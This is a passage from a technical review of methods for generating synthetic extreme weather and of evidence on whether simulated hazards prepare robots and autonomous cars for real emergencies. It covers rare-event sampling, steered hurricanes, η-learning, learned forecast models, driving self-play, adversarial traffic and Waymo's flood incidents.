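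The method also assumes that the largest events come from the same process as the large ones. If a river's ordinary floods come from snowmelt and the next extreme one comes from a dam collapse, the fitted curve doesn't account for it. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) also points out that extreme value theory provides no examples of the event. A return level of 187 mm doesn't specify where the rain falls or how long it lasts, so it isn't enough on its own to train a policy. The theory can supply a frequency for another generator to match.

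### Simulating the physics

A physics simulation produces whole events. *Beyond the record* (2026) notes that its equations of motion have no special boundary at a historical record, so a simulated atmosphere can become hotter than any on file while the equations still apply. However, Lancelin and colleagues estimate that accurate sampling requires a simulation at least ten times longer than the return period. A 1,000-year heat wave therefore needs at least 10,000 simulated years, which the best climate models are too slow to produce.

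Their remedy is to spend the computing time on the simulations that are heading for a disaster. They tested it on week-long summer heat waves over France and the American Midwest, using PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs fast enough for them to check the answers:

1. They trained a neural network to forecast PlaSim's weather, using 100 simulated years.
2. They started 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July.
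3. At set times, the network forecast how hot each simulation would be at the beginning of August.
4. The program duplicated the promising simulations and ended some of the others.
5. PlaSim continued from there, with the copies diverging because the atmosphere is chaotic.

The program corrects for the copying when it calculates probabilities, much as importance weights correct for oversampled ice, so producing many heat waves doesn't make them look common.

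The researchers compared the results with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim summers. With 400 simulations, their method gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, compared with about 50 years for 400 ordinary simulations. An older version of the method duplicated the simulations that were already hottest. Its estimates levelled off at return periods beyond about 100 years, as though heat waves could get no worse. Extreme value theory, fitted to 400 summers, gave ranges that contained the right answer, but for return periods around 10,000 years they were up to four times as wide as the new method's.

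The saving in computing time was generally larger for rarer events, and exceeded a factor of 100 for events with a return period of 10,000 years. One exception was the precision of the probabilities for France, where the gain peaked at a factor of about 25 and then fell to 10, probably because of sampling error. The weather patterns leading up to the simulated French heat waves resembled those in the 50,000 ordinary summers.

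Lancelin and colleagues also ran the neural network on its own for 50,000 summers. Its return periods were wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. The network was still accurate enough to select which PlaSim simulations to pursue, because ranking them takes less accuracy than producing the right number of heat waves. Using a learned model to guide the search and a physical model to produce the event is the most convincing way so far to go beyond the record. But the resulting extremes are PlaSim's, in a climate that isn't warming, and Lancelin and colleagues say they did not examine how faithfully PlaSim represents the real world.

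A similar combination has helped to forecast a real disaster, the floods in North China in July 2023. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes how researchers ran a detailed regional physics model and took the conditions at its edges from Pangu-Weather, a learned global model, instead of from a conventional global forecast. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

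### Steering a real storm towards disaster

Hakim and Agrawal, who turned Hurricane Fiona towards the American coast, searched more directly. Their search ran two-day forecasts and minimised this quantity:

J = (forecast − target)² + α × (change to the starting state) + β × (jump in the first hour)

The forecast is the height of a low pressure surface above the place where Hurricane Sandy came ashore. This height falls as a storm deepens. The second term of J penalises large departures from the real atmosphere, and the third prevents the search from filling the starting state with noise that dies away immediately. The search used NeuralGCM, a partly learned weather model that makes it possible to calculate how each number in the starting state affects J. It adjusted all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowered J, ran the forecast again and repeated this 1,000 times. The storm moved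 to the coast in the first hundred or so rounds, and after that it mostly became stronger.

How bad the storm gets depends on α, which the user picks:

| Penalty on changing the starting state | Lowest pressure after two days |
|---|---|
| No change allowed | 976 hPa |
| Ten times the standard penalty | 950 hPa |
| Five times the standard penalty | 940 hPa |
| Standard penalty | 919 hPa |
| No penalty | 896 hPa |

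Hakim and Agrawal call the choice arbitrary, so the 919 hPa storm isn't an estimate of how intense a storm could get. They checked its plausibility in several ways. When they fed the altered starting state to two finer versions of the model, each with its own separately trained component, the storm reached 927 and 929 hPa in almost the same place. Four other hurricanes gave similar results, between 922 and 936 hPa.

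The temperature of the upper-air disturbance that merges with the storm was also close to the limit of past observations. It reached −22 °C, while the record at a Virginia weather station for that date and hour, since 1963, is −21 °C. Hakim and Agrawal suggest that combining the probability of such a disturbance with the probability of a hurricane nearby might give a rough probability for the whole event. They also changed the starting temperatures at random 1,000 times, by a similar overall amount, and no run came near the steered storm. Producing that storm takes a very specific set of changes, which may almost never occur in the real atmosphere.

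The biggest doubt is about the storm itself, because the model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. The real Fiona had a central pressure of about 930 to 935 hPa throughout those two days, while the model's forecast from the real starting state never went below 976. Comparing the invented storm's 919 hPa directly with the real Sandy's 940 is therefore unreliable. Most of the strengthening came from changes to the surrounding weather rather than to the hurricane, and Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that the coarse grid could be the reason.

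### Why learned generators lose the tail

A purely learned generator would need much less computation. Typical ones, such as diffusion and flow-matching models, learn to turn random noise into something like the training data. The noise usually comes from the normal distribution, which has a light tail, so a value six standard deviations from the mean is far rarer than one three standard deviations away.

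That choice limits what the generator can produce. In a network G built from the simplest standard layers, the output changes by at most some fixed amount L for each unit of change in the noise z:

|G(z) − G(0)| ≤ L × |z|

To produce a value x far above G(0), the network needs noise of size about x/L, and the probability of noise that large falls roughly as exp(−x²/2L²). A heavy tail falls much more slowly, as x^(−1/ξ). So however large L is, the generator produces events beyond some level too rarely.

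If the probability that a quantity exceeds x falls as 1/x³, the level it exceeds once in a million draws is about 21.5 times the level it exceeds once in a hundred. For normal noise multiplied by a constant, the ratio is about 2. A network can increase its largest outputs to match the extremes in its data, so it may seem accurate within the range of that data and fail only beyond it.

Engineers can instead feed the generator heavy-tailed noise, or transform the data so that its tail is light and then reverse the transformation on the output. Either way, they must choose how heavy the tail should be, so the uncertainty about ξ remains. Light-tailed noise doesn't cause this problem for quantities with a natural upper limit, where ξ is negative.

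Too little training data also causes generators to miss extremes. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, trained a flow-matching model on six months of detailed US rainfall maps, and its output missed the heaviest rain in the 25-year record. They then trained new models on 2.5, 10 and 25 years of maps. The tail of the generated rainfall grew heavier each time, and with all 25 years it fell off at the right rate. Within that record, the shortage of data therefore mattered more than the type of noise.

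A developer can also lose rare events by training each new generator on the output of the last. Suppose floods occur in one record in a thousand on average. A training set of 1,000 records then has a 37% chance of containing no floods. Assume that each generator reproduces its training frequencies perfectly and that the next one trains on 1,000 of its outputs. Once a training set has no floods, no later generator can bring them back. The chance that they have disappeared is 73% by the fifth training set and 84% by the tenth. In the 16% of cases where floods remain in the tenth set, they are about six times too common on average, because random sampling can raise their frequency as well as lower it. Researchers call the gradual loss of rare cases model collapse, and real generators add other errors to this sampling effect.

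The usual way to avoid losing rare events is to keep the real data in every training set. If each set combines the original 1,000 records with 1,000 generated ones, a flood in the original records always makes up at least 1 in 2,000 of the total. This protects recorded rare events, but it can't help with an event missing from the original records.

### What η-learning adds

Chang and Sapsis designed their method, η-learning, for that case. In *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data*, an article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) news office, Chu (2026) describes it as generating plausible extremes without information about earlier ones. Chang and Sapsis's paper gives a more qualified account.

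The starting point is a theorem about ordinary training. If a network fits common events well and misjudges the unseen extremes, the distribution of its outputs must differ from the true one by an amount that depends on its error on those extremes. Chang and Sapsis therefore supply the distribution separately. Their network φ minimises

(average error on the examples) + λ × W(distribution of φ's severity, reference distribution)

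where W is the Wasserstein distance used in distributionally robust optimisation, λ sets how much it counts and severity is a single number, such as the highest rainfall anywhere on a map. The first term teaches the network what rainfall looks like. The second makes it produce extreme values as often as the reference distribution requires, whether or not it has seen any.

In the main experiment, the network turned coarse rainfall maps of the continental United States into detailed ones. The data covered 25 years, with 9,044 daily maps of each kind. The network learned how coarse patterns correspond to detailed ones from matching pairs for only the first six months, about 2% of the record, but the reference distribution came from the detailed maps for all 25 years. So its training didn't include the detailed maps of the worst storms, but it did include statistics on how bad those storms were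 and how often they occurred.

Chang and Sapsis checked the output in several ways, comparing it with an ordinary network trained on the same six months:

- The distribution of each day's highest rainfall closely matched the 25-year record, while the ordinary network missed the tail. This is the weakest check, because the training aimed directly at it.
- The average rainfall in places above a high threshold was also more realistic, although the training had not aimed at that.
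- The share of a map's total rain that fell in those places was less realistic at lower thresholds and more realistic at high ones.
- Compared with the real map for the same day, the typical error in rainfall was 8.1% larger than the ordinary network's. On the days with the highest peaks, it was between 9% and 10% larger. A standard measure of spatial similarity hardly changed, at 0.944 compared with 0.947.

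The method therefore produces about the right number of extreme days, but it can put the rain in the wrong place or on the wrong day. In one of Chang and Sapsis's examples, it produced an extreme storm on a day that had none. A simpler experiment shows why: matching one number doesn't determine the rest of the event. They hid the highest peak of an artificial landscape from the training data and trained twenty networks from different random starts. All had the right statistics, but the position of the peak varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 3.99, although the real peak was only 2.86 from the centre. Chang and Sapsis recommend treating the outputs as candidates that scientists could then test with detailed simulations.

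To go beyond the record, they replaced the real distribution with an invented one that had a heavier tail, and the network produced heavier rain. They say this doesn't validate the invented distribution or the rainfall amounts. In a separate test, when they changed the supplied tail from too light to too heavy, the error in the maps rose by about 21%.

Chu quotes Sapsis on the value of being able to "put a probability on an event that hasn't happened yet". In η-learning, the user supplies that probability from extreme value theory, physical reasoning or a guess. The article also gives the example of requesting a once-in-a-century storm over New York City, but the published experiment matched the highest rainfall anywhere in the country, so it doesn't test how well the method would work for one city. For training a policy, η-learning could be a sensible way to generate varied examples of an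 event whose frequency is already accepted. It can't reduce the uncertainty about that frequency, and six months of mostly milder weather provides little evidence of what a much worse storm looks like.

### What forecasting models do with storms they have never seen

The most direct test of whether a learned model can extrapolate comes from *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather and normally trains on data from 1979 to 2015. The data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which took out about a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three most intense classes.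 As a control, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on twenty Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The networks trained without strong cyclones could not forecast one. In a typical case, Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the forecasts from the full and control versions took the pressure below 970 hPa, the researchers' threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa, barely lower than the lowest tropical pressure in their training data. When the researchers started these networks with a cyclone already stronger than any in that data, the networks forecast that it would weaken. They did as well as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, so a user could not have detected the problem from their everyday scores.

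Sun and colleagues then removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Strong cyclones elsewhere partly made up for the missing ones. These networks forecast strong cyclones in that basin much better than the networks that had seen none. They generally did less well than the full version, but about as well for three of the thirteen western Pacific cyclones.

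But not every low-pressure storm helped. The reduced data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, and these did not prepare the networks for tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat released as water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

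A model trained on synthetic storms with the right central pressure but the wrong structure may learn nothing useful about hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal's storms come from a model that can't represent a hurricane's core, and η-learning matches a single measure of severity. Both could fail in this way, though nobody has checked.

### Dubai's rain

On 16 April 2024 the United Arab Emirates had the heaviest rain in its records. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm at Dubai airport, about a year and a half's worth, and 259.5 mm at the wettest station. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in twelve hours. The highest value there in the years covering the training of two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, was 33 mm.

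*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how the two models handled the storm. GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi's five-day forecast had the right timing and location, but its peak was below 33 mm.

GraphCast seems to have forecast more rain than the local record, which the cyclone experiment suggests it shouldn't be able to do. Sun and colleagues propose that it learned from similar storms in other places, which they call translocation, instead of extrapolating from weaker rain near Dubai. Their evidence is that the training data contain many storms between 20° and 50° north with the same kind of weather pattern and at least as much rain. They also found that regions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific influence GraphCast's rainfall forecast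 for Dubai. But they did not retrain GraphCast without those other storms, because it would have cost too much, so translocation remains a plausible but undemonstrated explanation.

The Dubai storm combined a southerly wind and a level of humidity that had each occurred in the region before, but never together. The combination carried an exceptional amount of moisture north. Many disasters that engineers want to simulate are unusual combinations of this kind, and the result is encouraging for engineers if the combination has occurred somewhere else.

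GraphCast was much less successful on the heaviest rain. Sun and colleagues looked at the five largest storms of the same type in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in twelve hours. These storms were within the range of the global data, though in its extreme tail, and GraphCast forecast them poorly. Rarity was only part of the reason. Neural networks also tend to learn broad patterns better than fine detail, which blurs small areas of intense rain. Extra synthetic examples might help with the rarity but would not necessarily fix the blurring.

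Cyclones that behave unusually can be as hard to predict as unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physical models overall, but did worse on the rare cyclones that turn abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Record-breaking weather and the newer models

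Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues published the first global assessment of learned models' forecasts of record-breaking weather in *Science Advances* in April 2026. They found that physical models forecast records better than learned models did. According to *Beyond the record*, they took this as evidence that learned models have a structural limit in unprecedented conditions.

Newer work disputes that conclusion. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares learned models that produce many possible forecasts with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The learned models were better at forecasting extreme heat, including records, in every region and at every lead time considered. They also missed fewer records, and weather station measurements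 confirmed the results. *Beyond the record* also challenges the claim that learned models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

Wessel and colleagues attribute the earlier findings largely to comparing single forecasts that estimate different things. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. A network trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average, 40 °C, so it never forecasts a new record. A physical model simulates one possible day, so it forecasts a new record half the time. A set of forecasts from a learned model can include both temperatures, which makes the comparison with the physical model fair.

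*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports more mixed results from an evaluation of 178 cyclones. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, the learned model FGN forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble did. GenCast, another learned model, did so for 78%. But both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, except at long lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. This error persisted after further training on more accurate weather data, and the distribution of their storms' strength still resembled that in ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds. A generator can inherit the same kind of error from the data it learned from, and adding more of its output to a training set would repeat it.

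The evaluation found one sign that the newer models have learned something about how cyclones work. Strong winds go with low central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. In Sun and colleagues' study, by contrast, FourCastNet's winds and pressures did not balance as physics requires within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even when the model had trained on all the data. The two tests measure different things, but both can help identify an implausible storm without a real one for comparison.

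The favourable results don't overturn the experiment with hidden cyclones. A heat record in one town may be ordinary for a town further south, and the newer models trained on data from both. FourCastNet, trained without strong cyclones, had no similar storm anywhere to learn from. It is also an older model that makes single forecasts. Tests of GenCast and FGN with complete training records can't show whether either would perform better with the same gap. On the present evidence, learned models can often produce credible events beyond a local record, especially when something comparable has happened elsewhere. There is much less reason to trust them with an event that has no counterpart in the data, which is the kind a policy would most need to practise on.

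### What would settle the question

None of these weather studies added synthetic extremes to a model's training and then tested it on real ones. Hakim and Agrawal propose this as future work, using training sets with controllable numbers of synthetic storms. Lancelin and colleagues suggest that their simulated heat waves could be used to train and test better weather networks. The closest existing evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that training on real cyclones from one ocean helps a model with cyclones in another. Their finding shows that real substitutes for a missing event can work.

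Sun and colleagues' set-up could provide the missing test. Researchers would remove the strong cyclones from the training data, add artificial ones, retrain the network and test it on real Category 5 storms. Comparing its forecasts with those of a network trained without strong cyclones and one trained on the full record would show how much of the gap between the two the artificial storms close. Researchers could also compare several generators to see which kind of storm helps, and vary the number of storms to see when the network begins to forecast hurricanes that don't occur. The generator must also be trained without the removed cyclones, so NeuralGCM, for instance, which learned from ERA5, would first have to be retrained on the reduced record.

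Such an experiment would test whether the storms are realistic enough to be useful, but not whether a generator has their frequency right. Researchers could test the frequency by pooling records from many sites. A lifetime of records from one town is too short to verify a 500-year rainfall level, but 1,000 independent sites should together exceed their 500-year levels about 120 times in sixty years. Researchers could fit a generator to the first half of the record, use it to estimate each site's 500-year level, and count how often rainfall exceeds those levels in the second half. Neighbouring sites share storms, so the effective number of sites would be smaller, and a warming climate changes the rates over time. Even so, a generator would clearly have failed if its 500-year levels were exceeded 600 times, or hardly ever.

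## Does simulated hardship prepare robots and vehicles for real emergencies?

The best evidence on whether simulated practice helps machines in real emergencies comes from robots. Researchers can train a robot's policy in simulation, run it on the physical machine and then deliberately make the task harder, because a robot that falls over usually needs a repair at worst. Nobody can test cars this way on public roads, so most of the evidence on driving comes from simulators, and the little from real roads consists mainly of breakdowns and accidents.

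### Robots outside the simulator

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn and flip the cube. The simulator varied properties such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers. It started with no variation and widened each range only when the policy did well at its edge. The physical hand solved moderately scrambled cubes in 60% of attempts and the most difficult ones in 20%. It also kept working, though less well, when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a stuffed giraffe, none of which the simulator had included. Policies that had reached wider ranges generally did better on the physical hand, but they had also trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

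*Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) tested a four-legged robot outdoors after training its controller in simulation. The controller relied on sensors in the joints and body, without a camera. The simulated ground was rigid, with features such as hills and steps, and training favoured terrain the robot could cross only some of the time. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which had appeared in the simulation.

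That is good evidence that practice can carry over to conditions outside the training set. A likely reason is that different surfaces disturb a leg in similar ways. Whether a foot sinks into snow or slips off a simulated step, it ends up out of position and the robot has to place it again. An emergency that calls for a response the robot has never practised would be much harder.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced an autonomous drone against three human champions in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), and the drone won 15 of 25 races. They had measured how the real drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, and added those differences to the simulation. They also described two limits that matter in an emergency. The drone had not been trained to recover from a crash, and its vision relied on the track looking much as it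 had during training. Human pilots can cope with changed lighting and often keep flying after they hit something.

### Cars that practise against themselves

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy developed at Apple that had driven only in simulation. The paper cites the walking robot and the racing drone as examples of the transfer techniques a driving policy would need before anyone could claim it works in the physical world.

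In self-play, a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that this is useful because the copies keep changing their behaviour as they learn, and they produce many dangerous moments that recordings of human drivers rarely contain.

In Apple's simulator, a single policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each world. The program randomly assigns each one different reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the traffic. No driver can see the others' weights, so each has to be ready for others to drive recklessly. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one eight-processor computer, without any human driving data. Most of that distance was uneventful, so the program discarded up to 80% of the training samples, removing those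 in which the outcome was close to the policy's prediction.

The cars learned some skills very late. They needed about 90 million km of driving to learn to merge reliably when an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway, and the full 1.6 billion km to handle three streams of traffic merging at a road closure. This supports the argument for simulation, because no company could collect that much practice on real roads.

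The researchers tested the policy on three public benchmarks, none of which used a real car. CARLA uses artificial towns and hand-designed hazards. nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, but formulas control the other vehicles once the test begins. Apple's policy beat the best earlier system on all three, even though those systems had been built or trained for the individual benchmarks.

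On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another vehicle made the crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car, or the scenario began with a collision already under way. Scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax last between 8 and 14 seconds, so those five collisions amount to one every 20 to 34 hours of simulated driving.

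The study's best-known figure comes from a separate long test, in which each simulated driver averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. But every road user in that test was a copy of the same policy, with settings that put safety first, and the simulator added less random noise than in training. The recorded scenes, where drivers went about a day between incidents, are also full of merges and difficult turns, which explains some of the gap. The researchers compare the long test with the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, but human drivers share the road with people who drive differently from them and are not always careful.

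The researchers attribute most of the remaining failures to faults in the benchmarks. In CARLA, 20% of the recorded infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react when the car tried to avoid them. They argue that a policy could prevent those collisions only by overfitting drastically to that type of scenario. This is a fair criticism of the test, but real cars must also handle the emergency of a person running into the road as well as they can.

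Self-play also can't produce a flood, however long it runs, because the road users are the only part of the world that learns.

### The same approach in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar approach, training on a detailed map of Tartu. They hope eventually to put a policy in a real car. Their better model scored 30 on CARLA's test routes, compared with 93 for Apple's. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters and trained on 57 to 630 years of simulated driving, compared with Apple's 9,500, so the low score doesn't show that the method is weak.

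The policy made meaningful progress on CARLA only if it had practised in cars whose steering and acceleration responded up to 10% more or less strongly than normal, by an amount it couldn't observe. Without that variation, it steered too much or too little. This test only moved the policy from one simulator to another, and a real car could differ in many more ways. The training also varied tyre grip, but only between friction coefficients of 0.7 and 1.3. The coefficient on ice is around 0.1, so the policy had no practice on slippery roads.

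The policy had also learned habits that suited the simulator. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that in 16% of them the car had gone round the stop line by using the oncoming lane, because the simulator penalised only crossing the line. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no crashes, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. This convention can work when both cars run copies of the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

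*SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for self-play in the real world. A small amount of human data may reduce it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of simulated tests. Adding thirty minutes of human driving lowered that to 16.8%, while three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. More varied roads helped much more. Without human data, the collision rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 3.2% with 10,000, with no clear further gain at 50,000.

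The Tartu policy was sometimes too bold and sometimes too timid. On tight turns, it could stop halfway despite having room to continue, which the researchers suspect happened because its training map had few such turns. They conclude that it still collides and leaves the road too often for real use. In these tests, it also received perfect information about every nearby vehicle, which no real sensor provides.

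### ADV-0 and recordings of dangerous traffic

Self-play leaves danger to emerge by itself. ADV-0, the method introduced in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, looks for it deliberately, but limits how far the attacks can depart from recorded traffic. The adversary controls another vehicle near the learning car. In theory, its best strategy is to choose path Y with a probability proportional to

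P(Y | traffic so far) × exp(−J(Y)/τ)

P is a forecast from a model trained on recorded traffic. J(Y) is the total reward the car would earn if the other vehicle took path Y, and τ sets how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths. The formula gives the most damaging distribution of paths within a fixed Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of normal traffic.

Suppose the other vehicle has a 20% chance of staying in its lane, which would earn the car a reward of 1.0, and a 1% chance of cutting in, which would reduce the reward to 0.8. Cutting in starts out one-twentieth as likely as staying in lane. With τ at 0.1, its relative probability rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, making it more than a third as likely. If the traffic model gives a path zero probability, it stays at zero no matter how large the factor is.

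The program can't calculate this for every possible path, so it approximates it:

1. The traffic model proposes a set of paths for the other vehicle.
2. The program estimates how much reward the car would earn against each one, using its recent drives through the same scene.
3. It draws one path at random, favouring those with low estimated reward, and the car practises against it.
4. From time to time, it retrains the traffic model to make the more harmful path in each of many pairs more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model.

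Retraining improves the car. Attacks that once caused trouble stop working, and those that still work become rare in the original model.

CAT, the earlier method, scores attacks only by their chance of causing a collision. ADV-0 also counts the reward the car loses when it stalls or leaves the road. When the program chose attacks by collision risk alone, 57% ended in a crash and 8% in some other failure. When it used the car's estimated reward, 51% ended in a crash and 21% in some other failure.

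The setting τ controls how severe the simulated hardship is. Near zero, the adversary almost always picks the worst path available, and the paper suggests that this overwhelms the car early in training. At 5, the adversary hardly favours dangerous paths, and the training resembles domain randomisation. A value of 0.1 worked best. The resulting policies weren't overcautious in ordinary recorded traffic. Averaged over six learning algorithms, they covered 74% of the route and crashed in 16% of scenes, compared with 69% and 21% for policies trained on replayed recordings.

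To test the policies on "real-world" dangerous events, the researchers searched recordings of real traffic for scenes with very little time to avoid a collision, vehicles passing through the same spot less than a second apart, harsh braking or unusual movements. Each policy then drove the car through simulations of these scenes. The table gives averages across the four kinds of scene, with the other vehicles reacting to the car. Its last column is the share of time in which avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than 6 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop.

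| Training | Near misses | Emergency braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| CAT | 83.0% | 44.8% |
| Rule-based attacks | 74.5% | 48.8% |
| Replayed recordings | 89.5% | 69.7% |

When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, ADV-0 still had the lowest near-miss rate, at 61%, compared with 85% for policies trained on replay. Training on synthetic attacks therefore also helped in dangerous situations that were not synthetic, which most of the earlier driving studies did not test.

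The result has some weaknesses. A near miss counts only if no collision follows, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more. The measures reported for these scenes don't include a crash rate, but the drop in emergency braking makes that explanation unlikely. The sample also seems small. Each of the four kinds of scene makes up between 3.2% and 7.4% of the data. If those are shares of the 500 recordings selected for the study, each kind has only about 16 to 37 scenes. Even the best policy had a near miss in most of these scenes.

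The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee about real traffic. If D is the average KL divergence between the adversary and the original traffic model, then

reward in real traffic ≥ reward under attack − [γ√2/(1 − γ)] × V × √D

where V is the largest value a situation can have and γ discounts later rewards. With a typical γ of 0.99, the bracket is about 140. The subtracted term is then smaller than V only if D is below about 0.00005, and an adversary that close to normal traffic would barely be an adversary. For any useful attack, the guarantee is likely to be too loose to rule out very poor performance. Like the guarantees described earlier, it also has a limited range, and covers only events that the traffic model considers plausible.

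### Waymo and the floods

In December 2025, KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that the company had stopped its service in the city because of a flash flood warning. On 6 February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, whose examples included the flooded cul-de-sac mentioned at the start of this report. The generator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large collection of videos.

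On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it away. Ten days later, the company filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The American road safety regulator said the software might let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads, according to the L.A. Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The wording suggests the car might react to something before driving on, which would make the problem at least partly one of judgement, but the quote doesn't show what the software had detected.

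Waymo did not have a full repair ready, so it sent the cars an interim update and tightened its weather restrictions. It also limited access to places where flash floods might occur, as Engadget reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis*. Despite these measures, another Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta in May, and the company paused its service there too. Infobae, in *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), also lists pauses that month in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

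On 18 November, 58.7 mm of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had put fewer cars on the road because of the forecast, but the mayor said at least five got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff took half an hour to move it to the roadside by remote control. Waymo suspended service shortly after 11 that morning and resumed it the next day. On 23 November it suspended service again, this time before the forecast storms arrived. The L.A. Times, in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), quotes the company as saying that operating responsibly means "knowing when to stay off the roads".

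Waymo hasn't said that it trained on simulated floods, so we can't conclude that such training failed. Nor did it specify in its announcement which simulations it uses for training and which for testing. *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (TTNews, 2026) describes the simulated worlds as training for unusual situations in general. A Waymo spokeswoman declined to tell the reporter whether the company had simulated stopped school buses or mass power cuts, both of which had already caused trouble for its cars. She said the model "can simulate virtually any scene".

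The Waymo case shows only that a company's cars can handle a hazard badly even when the company is able to simulate it. Waymo may have left floods out of training, trained on floods that were unlike the real ones, or trained on good simulations that prevented even more incidents. Public information isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

The flooded cul-de-sac would have been a poor place to learn the necessary judgement anyway, because any driver can tell that a street with furniture floating in it is impassable. It is much harder to tell whether a dark patch on a fast road is 5 cm or 50 cm deep, and an error in either direction causes problems. The San Antonio car drove on when it should have stopped, while the San Francisco cars stopped and blocked traffic. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Engadget, 2026) describes the San Francisco cars as seemingly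 "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. Training that only makes a policy more cautious around water could reduce the first kind of failure and increase the second.

### The evidence that would settle it

News reports cover only the failures. Five cars got stuck in San Francisco, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many others drove through the same water or took a different route. To judge the training, researchers would need to know how many emergencies the cars encountered, what happened in each one, and which simulated hazards the software had been trained on.

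The most direct test would compare two versions of the software that differ only in whether they trained on synthetic extremes. Once both had passed its usual safety checks, a company would assign them to its cars at random and record what happened whenever a car encountered a flooded road. If one version failed in 10% of these encounters and the other in 5%, the company would need about 430 encounters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the cars running each version encountered fifty flooded roads a year, the test would take more than eight years. For rarer emergencies, the comparison would be impractical unless several companies pooled their results.

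Engineers could get a quicker but less complete answer by running the second version in the same cars without letting it control them. It would receive the same sensor data and record what it would have done. This would show whether it would have stopped before the water, but not what would have happened after it chose a different action. Engineers can study some of those consequences on a test track by flooding a real road to different depths, comparing policies on it and checking the simulator's predictions, but only for hazards they can stage safely.

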